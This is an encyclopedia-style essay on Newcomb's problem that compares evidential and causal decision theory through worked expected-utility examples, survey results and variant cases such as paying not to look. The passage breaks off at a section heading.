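# Newcomb's Problem and the Limits of Instrumental Rationality

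## The advice to take the best means, and the problem that divides it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised it. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's at Princeton and brought it into print in 1969. An agent may take one box or two, and a very reliable predictor has already decided how much money to leave in them by forecasting what she will do. There is a short argument for taking one box and another for taking both, and each seems to be a plain application of the advice to do whatever best gets you what you want.

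Philosophers call that advice instrumental rationality. Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, describes it as taking necessary and effective means to one's ends. For example, someone who has decided to give up smoking should stop buying cigarettes. Instrumental rationality concerns the choice of means, not ends, so a burglar can be as instrumentally rational as a surgeon. Almost all philosophers accept that it is at least part of acting rationally, and some hold that it is the whole. So if people who accept the advice disagree about what following it requires in a particular case, the problem affects more than one school of philosophy.

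### The instrumental recipe

Means often have uncertain results, so an agent told to "take the best means" needs a way to compare a good chance of a small gain with a poor chance of a large one. Decision theory provides one. Some philosophers see it as containing a theory of instrumental rationality, or as simply being one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes. Decision theory takes the agent's ends as fixed and represents them by utilities, which are numbers for how much she values each possible outcome. It also uses her credences, which are degrees of belief measured from 0 to 1, and a list of her options, which are the acts she can perform. She should choose the option that best serves her ends in the light of her credences. This is usually measured by expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable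 each outcome is if she takes that option.

The words "if she takes that option" carry more weight than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* brings this out with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So he had better not study. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that passing is worth 100 to him and that studying costs him 10:

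| | He passes | He fails |
|---|---|---|
| He studies | 90 | −10 |
| He does not study | 100 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 10 in both columns, as he says, but studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 40% if he does not. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and that of not studying is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40, so he should study.

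The student has misused the principle of dominance, by which one should prefer an option that is better in every state of the world. The principle applies only if the states do not depend on the choice, and passing an exam does depend on studying for it. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright trace this condition through the formal theory, from the statistician Leonard Savage to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Savage gave each state a single probability, so he could not represent a chance that changes with the act. Jeffrey solved this by giving each act its own set of probabilities.

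Probability theory can supply the numbers in such a row as conditional probabilities, which measure how probable each state is, given that the agent performs the act. This works well for the student, but a coin example shows why it may not work everywhere. Suppose that a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and that nobody knows which. Before any toss, the probability of heads on the second toss is 50%. Given heads on the first, it rises to 82%. The first toss is evidence about the coin's bias, but it has no effect on the second toss.

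A state can depend on an act in two ways. The act may help to produce the state, or it may be a sign of it. Studying for an exam both helps a student pass and is a sign that the student will pass. Most of what people do on purpose is like this, and in such cases nobody has to ask which kind of dependence the recipe needs.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's story separates the two kinds. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or both boxes, which they call two-boxing. Before she came in, a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is very reliable, nothing she does now can alter the contents, and she knows all of this.

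| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that she cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and is 99% confident that the predictor has got her right, whichever choice she makes. With conditional probabilities in the formula, the two options come out as follows:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
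- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing is worth ninety times as much. The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. If the million is in the box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. In either case she is $1,000 better off with both boxes, so she should take both.

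This table has the same structure as the student's. A one-boxer can argue that the two-boxer is repeating the student's mistake, since the left-hand column is far more probable if she takes one box than if she takes two. The two-boxer can reply that studying helps the student pass, whereas leaving the $1,000 behind does not help to put the million dollars in the box.

Redrawing the table does not settle the matter, though it is a natural thing to try. Schmidtz and Wright set beside it a second table whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong":

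| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row is better in every column, and one-boxing looks obvious because the first column is much more probable. (With the 90% predictor that Schmidtz and Wright use, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.) Their test for dominance reasoning is whether the states can be divided so that one option is better in every column and the probability of each column does not depend on the act. The test is sensible, but the meaning of "depend" is in dispute. If evidence counts as dependence, the first table fails the test, because her act is strong evidence about the prediction. If only causal influence counts, the first table passes and the second is misleading, because the prediction has already been made and her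 choice determines whether it is right.

### How good the predictor has to be

The predictor of the story is close to infallible, which can leave the impression that the puzzle comes from something uncanny in his powers. It does not, and a little algebra shows why. Write M for the million, K for the thousand, and p for the agent's credence that the predictor is right, whichever way she chooses. One-boxing has an expected value of pM. Two-boxing brings K for certain, and brings M as well if the predictor has made a mistake, so its expected value is (1 − p)M + K. One-boxing is ahead when

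pM > (1 − p)M + K,

which simplifies to p > ½(1 + K/M). With a thousand and a million, K/M is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. At exactly that accuracy both options are worth $500,500. Below it, the expected-value argument and the dominance argument both favour two boxes and there is no puzzle. Anywhere above 50.05% they conflict, so a predictor hardly better than a tossed coin is good enough.

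The threshold depends on the amounts in the boxes. If the transparent box holds $500,000, the predictor has to be right more than 75% of the time for the arguments to conflict.

David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) states the result in a slightly more general form. Its p is the average of two credences: that the prediction is right given that the agent takes the thousand, and that it is right given that she leaves it. The averaging matters because a good track record can be worthless as evidence. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes, and that a predictor forecasts "two boxes" for everybody, so the opaque box is always empty. He is right 99% of the time. But he is certain to be right about an agent who takes both boxes and certain to be wrong about one who doesn't, so the average is 50%, and his record gives nobody a reason to leave the thousand. The "99%"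 of the standard story therefore has to hold for each choice separately.

### Why this is a limit case

When two people disagree about what to do, it is usually because they want or believe different things. One patient accepts an operation and another refuses it because the second fears pain more or trusts the surgeon less. Both can be following the instrumental advice to take the best means to their ends, since which means is best depends on what each patient wants and believes.

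In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers both want only money. They agree that the agent cannot influence what is in the box, that an agent who takes one box will very probably find $1 million in it, and that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. They disagree about what "serves" means in the advice to "choose the option that best serves your ends", that is, about how an act must be related to an end to serve it.

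The ordinary notion of a means does not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia article on instrumental rationality lists several ways a means can be related to its end. It can cause the end, as flicking a switch causes a room to light up. It can be part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, or a precondition of it, as registering for a conference is a precondition of attending. A means may also have only some chance of helping. Leaving the thousand dollars behind is not on this list, because it does nothing to bring the million about. A two-boxer will conclude that it is only a symptom of being rich, not a means to it. A one-boxer will find the list too narrow, since an agent who wants money will almost certainly get a million if she takes one option and almost certainly will not if she takes the other.

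Each position has grown into a general theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would lead to the best outcome, given what the act cannot affect. One-boxers also argue that they end up richer than two-boxers, and causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality.

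The claim that beliefs are shared needs one qualification. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice did not affect the contents. They would take one box if they could not rule out some influence on the prediction, or if all they knew was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000. These are reasonable answers to three different problems, of which only the first is Newcomb's. It is easy to start with Newcomb's problem and end up answering one of the others, because outside philosophy a correlation that strong nearly always has a causal explanation.

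### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

The same conflict can arise without a predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who are kept apart each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If the two are psychological twins who think alike and know it, a twin who cooperates can be nearly sure that the other is cooperating too. He also knows that he cannot influence the other's choice. He should therefore cooperate if he goes by the conditional probabilities, but not if he goes by dominance.

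Nozick had already described a dilemma between twins. Lewis made a bolder claim, that every such dilemma simply is a Newcomb problem, or two of them side by side, one for each prisoner. He first retells the dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner may take a visible thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. One prisoner's situation then comes to three facts:

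1. He is offered a thousand, to take or leave.
2. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now affects whether he will.
3. He gets the million if and only if his fellow prisoner does not take the thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two facts, but its third is that he gets the million if and only if someone predicts that he will not take his thousand. Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, because it was put in the past only to place it beyond the agent's influence. A simultaneous or later prediction would work as well if he cannot affect it. No one needs to make a prediction either, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could support one. The best such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the agent in a replica of his predicament to see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate,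 a pattern of bits in a computer or, Lewis adds, beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the fellow prisoner.

The low threshold matters because real prisoners are poor copies of each other, and with a thousand and a million at stake, a poor copy is enough. Lewis concludes that people who would leave the thousand when the predictor is reliable and people who would cooperate with a like-minded partner hold "one opinion in two guises". The same is true of people who, like Lewis, would take the thousand in both cases, however close the resemblance.

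Lewis also answers those who distrust intuitions about outlandish cases by pointing out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". The dilemmas are common, but the clash between the two arguments is less clearly so, for a reason that he grants in a footnote. Stakes of a thousand to one are unusual. If betraying a partner saves a prisoner one year in jail, and the partner's silence would save him two, K/M is one half, and the arguments conflict only if the prisoner is more than 75% confident, on average, that the two of them will choose alike. Finding the partner predictable is not enough. A prisoner who thinks that his partner is 90% likely to betray him, whatever he does himself, has an average of only 50%, the same as with the lazy predictor. Many real dilemmas will fall short of the required confidence, and in those both arguments favour betrayal.

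Other cases have been proposed as realistic versions of the problem. Nozick imagined a man, called Joe in Schmidtz and Wright's retelling, who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a heritable disease associated with a bent for academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but it occurs to him that if he chose athletics instead, he would be less likely to be that man's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on such grounds. The case has the same causal structure as Newcomb's problem, with a common cause behind both the act and the state, and it draws most people towards the two-boxer's reasoning. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the essay collection of that title, suggests that monetary policy and first-past-the-post elections might provide further instances.

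These cases differ in the opportunities they offer for causal intervention, and the difference may matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia article on causal decision theory reports that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran sorts Newcomb-like problems this way. Changing only the agent's final act would leave the contents of the opaque box as they were, but intervening earlier, on the character that the predictor studied, would change both the act and the contents. In Joe's case the earliest cause is his parentage, which no resolution of his can change.

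### How opinion divides

Nozick tried the problem on friends and students. He wrote in 1969 that almost all of them found the answer obvious, but "these people seem to divide almost evenly", and many on each side thought the other side silly. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), which quotes the remark, adds that Newcomb himself was a one-boxer. Most of the readers who wrote in after Martin Gardner presented the problem in his *Scientific American* column were one-boxers too. But the novelist Isaac Asimov chose both boxes, to assert his free will against a predictor he identified with God.

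*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that of 652 readers who sent in an answer, 483, or about 74%, would take one box. It also reports two new experiments with a version of the story set on a game show. In the first, 84.8% of 99 participants one-boxed. In the second, 66.3% of 92 participants two-boxed after small changes to the materials. The second version added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine gathers its information before the show, and its comprehension questions covered cases in which the machine is wrong as well as cases in which it is right. The experimenters suspect that many one-boxers tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link, and that the new questions stopped participants from doing so.

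If so, much of the popular support for one-boxing comes from people who do not share the two-boxer's beliefs about the case. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The experimenters also switched recruitment platforms between the two studies, so they cannot say which change made the difference, and they excluded roughly seven in ten of the original participants from each sample for failing the checks. In an earlier experiment, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky used similar wording to try to rule out backward causation, and 65% of the 40 participants still took one box.

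Professional philosophers know the stipulations better, but they are also split. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of academic philosophers, 39.0% accept or lean towards two boxes and 31.2% accept or lean towards one. Some other answer was chosen by 30.8%, such as accepting both, rejecting both, taking an intermediate view, calling the question too unclear, denying that there is a fact of the matter, or being undecided. The percentages cover 1,071 people. A further 714, two-fifths of everyone who completed the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

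Among respondents who chose either one-boxing or two-boxing, about 23% of those who work on decision theory favoured one-boxing, compared with 46% of the others. Training in decision theory may correct a mistake, or the subject may attract people who already think in causal terms. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations. But the specialists who favour one-boxing are unlikely to have misunderstood the problem.

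## Evidential decision theory: choose the act that would be the best news

Richard Jeffrey dealt with the student who saw no point in studying by giving each act its own set of probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) asks for nothing more. If a good outcome is more probable given an act, that counts in favour of the act, whether the act would help to produce the outcome or would only be a sign of it. In Jeffrey's formula, the value of an act A is

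V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, V(O) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(O | A) is her credence in that outcome, given that she performs A.

Philosophers call this quantity news value. Suppose a reliable friend tells the agent in Newcomb's problem only that she will take just the opaque box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she will be 99% confident of getting a million dollars, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If the friend had told her that she would take both boxes, it would be $11,000. An option's news value is how good her prospects would look if she learned that she would choose it. Arif Ahmed sums up the theory in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) as the instruction "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

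### Why the columns of the table do not matter

Newcomb's problem looked quite different when the columns of the table changed from "full" and "empty" to "right" and "wrong". The change makes no difference to Jeffrey's formula. Written with states S, it becomes

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S),

and it gives the same answer however one divides the possibilities into states. Savage's formula, which uses the plain probability P(S) in place of P(S | A), does not. Take an agent who thinks that she is equally likely to choose one box or two, and who therefore gives the million a 50% chance of being there:

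| Probabilities used | Columns | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(S given A) | Full, empty | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| P(S given A) | Right, wrong | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| P(S) | Full, empty | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| P(S) | Right, wrong | $990,000 | $11,000 |

With Savage's formula, she should take both boxes if she draws one table and one box if she draws the other.

The difference arises because splitting a column leaves V(A) unchanged. Suppose we split a column S in two, according to whether some further fact T holds. V(A and S) was already an average over those two cases, weighted by how probable each is given A and S. Since P(S | A) × P(T | A and S) = P(S and T | A), the split replaces one term of the sum with two that add up to it. Any two tables can be split in this way until they have the same columns, so they must give A the same value.

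With Jeffrey's formula, evidentialists (defenders of EDT) therefore don't have to find columns that are independent of the act. They can even do without states, which helps when no suitable ones exist. An exercise in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives an agent a choice between £10 for certain and a coin toss for £20 or nothing. Nobody will toss the coin if she takes the £10, so "the coin lands heads" is not a state that could hold whichever option she takes. But she can still calculate that both options are worth £10 from their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes.

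### The case for the theory

To apply EDT, an agent needs only her values and credences. She does not have to know what causes what, or even what causation is. This is convenient because causation has no agreed definition, whereas probabilistic independence can be defined in one line. Bertrand Russell thought philosophy should drop the word "cause" altogether. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's earlier book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, identifies this simplicity as one of Ahmed's two main claims for EDT, the other being that its recommendations are rational. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that EDT is a single theory, whereas causal decision theory (CDT) is now a family of theories that disagree in some cases.

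The theory is simple, and it rarely goes wrong in everyday decisions. Ahmed imagines having to bet a dollar on one of two racehorses, Red Cadeaux and Dunaden. He is 75% confident that Red Cadeaux will win. Winning on Red Cadeaux is worth 8 to him, winning on Dunaden is worth 10 because the odds are longer, and losing is worth nothing. The news values are 0.75 × 8 = 6 and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so he should back Red Cadeaux. A causal theorist would agree, since his bet neither influences the race nor gives him evidence about it. The two theories also agree when an act is correlated only with things that it causes, as studying is with passing.

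*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a case that is awkward for evidential decision theory. An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she nearly always takes the $1. Then taking the $100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so by Jeffrey's formula she should take the $1, which confirms her belief about herself. If she were certain of taking the $1, the formula would leave the value of taking the $100 undefined, because the probability of an outcome given an act is undefined when the act has probability zero. An evidentialist can blame the agent's very odd prior opinion, but the example shows that her credences about her own acts can affect what she ought to do, even in a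 choice this easy.

Jeffrey's treatment of value provides a further argument for EDT. In his theory, V applies to anything that could be true, so an agent can value a sunny day, a full box and her own act on one scale. An act's expected utility is how much she would like it to be true that she performs it. An agent who follows EDT will therefore never choose one act while wishing to hear that she was going to choose another. Causal theorists have to accept that a rational agent sometimes will, because they hold that she should take both boxes even though she would be happier to learn that she was about to take one. They reply that preferring something as news is different from preferring it as an object of choice.

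The evidentialist's advantage here lasts only while the agent knows what she has done and nothing more. When the one-boxer opens her box and finds the million, she can see that she could have taken another $1,000.

Ahmed also thinks that EDT gives a more accurate picture of what an agent is. A person's deliberation is part of the world, and other things influence it just as they influence her digestion. It would therefore be unsurprising if her choices carried information about what came before them. Ahmed develops this idea elsewhere using bets on the past.

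### The charge of managing the news

Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) first praises evidential decision theory as simple, elegant and powerful, then calls it "not quite right" because in Newcomb problems it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The one-boxer gives up $1,000 for very good evidence about something she cannot control. Lewis compares her to an ostrich, which supposedly buries its head to avoid seeing danger. She also resembles someone who, in a case where smoking is harmless, gives it up because a lesion that causes cancer also makes people want to smoke. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* says more generally that a causal theorist tries to improve the world she finds herself in, while an evidentialist tries to give herself good news about it.

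It is possible to say exactly which part of the formula Lewis objects to. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, divide the facts that matter into upstream factors K, which the act cannot influence, and downstream factors C, which it can. Jeffrey's formula then becomes

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × V(K and C and A)],

with the outer sum over K and the inner sum over C. Putting P(K) in place of P(K | A) turns this into a causal formula. In Newcomb's problem K is what the opaque box contains, and the charge is that the agent's choice should not alter the weight she gives to it.

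Evidentialists can fairly object to being compared to an ostrich. The ostrich wants to feel safe, but news value does not measure feelings. Ahmed would reserve "ostrich-like" for a theory that told people to tamper with their own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that made everything seem fantastic. An evidentialist has no reason to take the pill, because by her present credences things are no more likely to be fantastic if she takes it than if she doesn't. But one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box actually contains money.

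The more important answer is that an agent who wants to know how well she will do if she performs A should consider the possibilities in which she performs A, and P(K | A) is the probability of K in those possibilities. If she cares only about outcomes, she seems to have no further reason to discount a good outcome just because her act indicates it without causing it. To have such a reason, it seems she would need to care about her own part in getting rich as well as about being rich, and her own part was not one of her ends.

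A causal theorist will say that this gets the role of causation wrong. On their view, causation is part of pursuing any end rather than an extra end, and leaving $1,000 behind is no way to pursue money. At this point each side is restating its view of how an act serves an end. Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT, but they admit that Newcomb's problem does not prove it. Functional decision theory (FDT), the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run, also favours one-boxing, but not because one-boxing is good news. To establish the charge against EDT, Lewis's side needs a case in which EDT's advice looks bad to both one-boxers and two-boxers.

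### Paying not to look

One such case starts from the common view that free information can do no harm. The statistician I. J. Good argued for this in 1967, and people now call the result Good's theorem. Ahmed's horse race shows how it works. If he bets straight away, his best bet is worth 6. But if an infallible tipster offers to name the winner first for free, there is a 75% chance that she will name Red Cadeaux and he will collect 8, and a 25% chance that she will name Dunaden and he will collect 10. The offer therefore makes his position worth 8.5. The tip helps because he can choose the better bet in each case instead of one bet for both, and the average of the larger amounts can never be less than the larger of the two bets' averages. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, sets out and criticises the proof, which has this comparison at its core.

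In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses. The predictor knew she would have this opportunity, and his forecast of her final choice stays 99% accurate whether or not she looks.

1. If she looks and sees a million, she can have $1,001,000 with both boxes or $1,000,000 with one. Her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, because she can see them. She takes both.
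2. If she looks and sees nothing, she can have $1,000 or $0. Again she takes both.
3. She can work this out beforehand, so looking is evidence that the predictor forecast two boxes. Looking is therefore worth only $11,000, the same as two-boxing without a look.
4. If she does not look, she will take one box, which is worth $990,000.

The difference is $979,000, and an agent who follows EDT and values every dollar equally would pay up to that much not to look. A causal theorist takes both boxes whether or not they look, so they expect looking to change nothing and would pay nothing to avoid it.

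Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming. An agent who expects information to make her worse off ought to be able to leave it unused. Our agent could look and still take one box. Before looking, she would value that plan at $990,000, the same as not looking. But she knows she would not follow it, so she pays to protect herself from her own later choice.

For this reason, Isaacs and Levinstein think the case is less damaging than it seems. If the agent could commit herself to one-boxing, she would do that instead and have no objection to looking. Causal theorists can hardly object to self-protection in itself, since they generally concede, as Weirich reports, that someone who foresees Newcomb's problem may rationally turn himself into a one-boxer before the prediction.

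Good's theorem does not strictly count against her either. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's requirements, and one of them, that the states be independent of the acts, fails for the evidentialist. Her credence that the box is empty is 1% given that she takes one box without looking, and 99% given that she looks. A causal theorist will answer that looking does not empty the box, so the states are independent in the sense that matters. As with dominance, the dispute is over what "depend" means.

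Michael Nielsen's *Only CDT Values Knowledge* (2024) makes the objection more ambitious by deriving CDT from the principle that knowledge is valuable. Philosophers often motivate CDT as a repair to decision theory for the sake of Newcomb's problem, which won't persuade anyone who thinks no repair is needed. If the principle that knowledge is valuable is as secure as it sounds, evidentialists have to give up something they would have accepted before they heard of Newcomb's problem.

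The best reply is that "look before you leap" is not a platitude and may be false, as Ahmed and Salow (2017) argue in *Don't Look Now*. They would replace it with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is often a good way to do that. In the horse race, for example, the bet depends on the tip. But the agent who looks inside the opaque box takes both boxes whatever she finds, so looking does not make her act depend on what is inside.

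Causal theorists also need exceptions to the rule that one should never refuse free information. For example, learning who did it can spoil a crime novel. Another of Schwarz's cases is closer to Newcomb's problem. An agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, he put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If he expected her not to look, he put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she does not look, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 by a causal calculation made before she decides whether to look. If she looks, she will conclude that he expected it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by the same calculation. So a causal theorist should refuse to look, even though looking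 is free.

The natural response is to restrict the principle to cases in which looking is not itself a sign of something that matters. This also excludes the opaque box, because looking inside it is such a sign, so the restricted principle no longer counts against EDT. A causal theorist could try to find a restriction that excludes the window and keeps the opaque box, but she would have to defend it without assuming that only causal dependence matters.

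### The prisoner and the red light

Isaacs and Levinstein therefore built a case in which no later choice is at stake. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will free their prisoner, John, if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. John sees a coloured light on two occasions. If the coin landed heads, each light has a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red. If it landed tails, the chances are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red. The kidnappers then erase his memory. John is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and must decide whether to pay.

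Paying cannot change how the coin landed. What it changes is how much bad news a red light carries, which is easiest to see with 1,000 prisoners who pay and 1,000 who refuse. On average, the numbers are:

| | Prisoners tortured | Red lights seen | Red lights seen by those facing torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 500 | 1,090 | 945 (86.7%) |
| Refusers | 500 | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

Rigging the device adds 90 red lights, half of which go to prisoners whom the kidnappers will free. If John pays now, that is evidence that he also pays on the other occasion, so he may have rigged this light earlier and forgotten doing so. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his credence that he faces torture is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he refuses. Lowering that credence by 3.3 percentage points is worth more than a dollar, so he should pay according to EDT. According to both CDT and FDT, he should keep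 his dollar.

Memory loss makes some of this controversial. On one minority view, John learns from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once, and the two percentages are equal. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by making one of the lights bright and the other dim, so that he never has the same experience twice, and the figures above hold for that version. They also offer a version with twins for readers who count forgetting as a failure of rationality. On the "tickle defence", John's knowledge of his own motives already gives him any information his act could. They argue that this defence does not help, because what matters is what he actually does.

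They compare John to a migraine sufferer whom a biotech company warns the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send her some false warnings, so that each warning is less upsetting. Paying the fee would be silly, and EDT does not recommend it, since she will have as many migraines either way. But once a warning has arrived, she would be pleased to learn that she had paid. Similarly, John is in effect paying a dollar for evidence that he paid a dollar earlier.

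An evidentialist could also require that an option be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would plausibly change the verdict, but they distrust the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option. Ahmed instead accepts that, in cases of this general kind, EDT recommends acts that "scramble their own signals of bad news", and he defends those acts. On John's evidence, torture is less probable if he pays, and according to EDT this is the probability that should guide his choice.

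That reply is consistent, but it leaves the evidentialist without one of her favourite arguments, that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. John can't make a similar argument, because the kidnappers torture half of the prisoners who pay and half of those who refuse.

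## Causal decision theory: choose the act that would do the most good

According to causal decision theory (CDT), John should keep his dollar because nothing he does now can change how the coin landed. CDT uses the same options, credences and utilities as evidential decision theory (EDT), but it weights facts outside the agent's influence by her unconditional credence in them rather than by how probable they are given her act.

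Besides making this seemingly small change to the formula, causal decision theorists have to specify which facts an act cannot influence, or what would happen if the agent performed it. They have done so in several ways.

### What would happen if she took one box

The earliest version comes from a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it and made it public in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Stalnaker's idea was to replace conditional probabilities with the probabilities of counterfactuals, which are statements of what would happen if something were done. The expected utility of an act is then

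U(A) = Σ P(A > O) × V(O),

where A > O means that outcome O would result if the agent did A.

P(A > O) is easy to confuse with P(O | A). The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes them with an example from the Second World War. Suppose that Germany's attempts to build nuclear weapons succeeded in 1944. If we ask what would have happened, we imagine Hitler using the weapons and perhaps winning the war. But if we suppose we have discovered that the attempts did succeed, we still know that he used no such weapons, so we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped him. Conditional probabilities involve the second kind of supposition, but a causal theorist thinks that an agent weighing her options should use the first.

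In Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Her choice does not alter the contents, so p is the same for both options, and their expected utilities are:

- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 and, as Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, point out, this is so whatever the agent's credences are. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, p will be about 1% and her options are worth $10,000 and $11,000. If she is sure that she will take one, they are worth $990,000 and $991,000. The predictor's reliability affects how rich she expects to be, but not what she should do. (In some other problems, the ranking itself changes with what the agent expects to choose, and this causes CDT serious trouble.)

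The calculation works only if we read the counterfactuals in a particular way. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a perfect predictor and an agent who has just taken both boxes and left with $1,000. Many people can hear both of these remarks about her as true:

- If she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so she would have got the million.
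- If she had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two, so she would have got nothing.

The first is a backtracking counterfactual, which lets the past differ to fit the supposed act. If Stalnaker's formula uses backtracking counterfactuals, one-boxing has a much higher expected utility than two-boxing. Using the word "would" is therefore not enough to make a theory causal. Causal theorists must also specify that they hold fixed everything except the agent's choice and whatever that choice influences.

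### Weighting the ways things might depend on the act

Gallow uses a bet to illustrate another weakness in Stalnaker's formula. For $100, an agent can buy a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. She would lose either $99 or $100, so she should obviously decline. But perhaps there is no fact about how the coin would land if she bought the ticket. In that case, it is not true that she would lose $99 or that she would lose $100. If she gives both counterfactuals a credence of zero, the formula gives buying the ticket an expected utility of zero, the same as declining.

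Lewis solved this with dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present options. She weights each hypothesis K by her credence in it:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K).

A dependency hypothesis can be about chances. In the coin example, the hypothesis is that if she bought the ticket, she would have a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100. Buying is therefore worth −$99.50.

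The student who was wondering whether to study makes a fuller illustration. His chance of passing was 90% if he studied and 40% if he did not. One way to produce those figures is with three hypotheses about how passing depends on studying:

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | He studies | He does not study |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would pass either way | 0.4 | 90 | 100 |
| He would pass only if he studied | 0.5 | 90 | 0 |
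| He would fail either way | 0.1 | −10 | 0 |

The expected utilities are 80 for studying and 40 for not studying, as before. His original columns, "he passes" and "he fails", each combined cases where studying would make a difference with cases where it would not. Once the table separates these cases, not studying is no longer better in every state. In Newcomb's problem, the only two hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, and two-boxing is better on both.

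Brian Skyrms uses the same formula, but his K's describe the factors outside the agent's influence that help determine the outcome, such as her genes or the contents of a box. He chose them because he found ordinary counterfactuals ambiguous and wanted to rely on them as little as possible. Gallow proves that each option has the same expected utility whether we use Lewis's K's or Skyrms's, provided that each K, together with the act, fixes the chances of the outcomes, the agent's credences match those chances, and one set of K's subdivides the other. Ordinary examples meet these conditions. Armendt nevertheless thinks that the early versions of CDT, though very similar in spirit, differ in philosophically important ways.

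### Moving probability to nearby worlds

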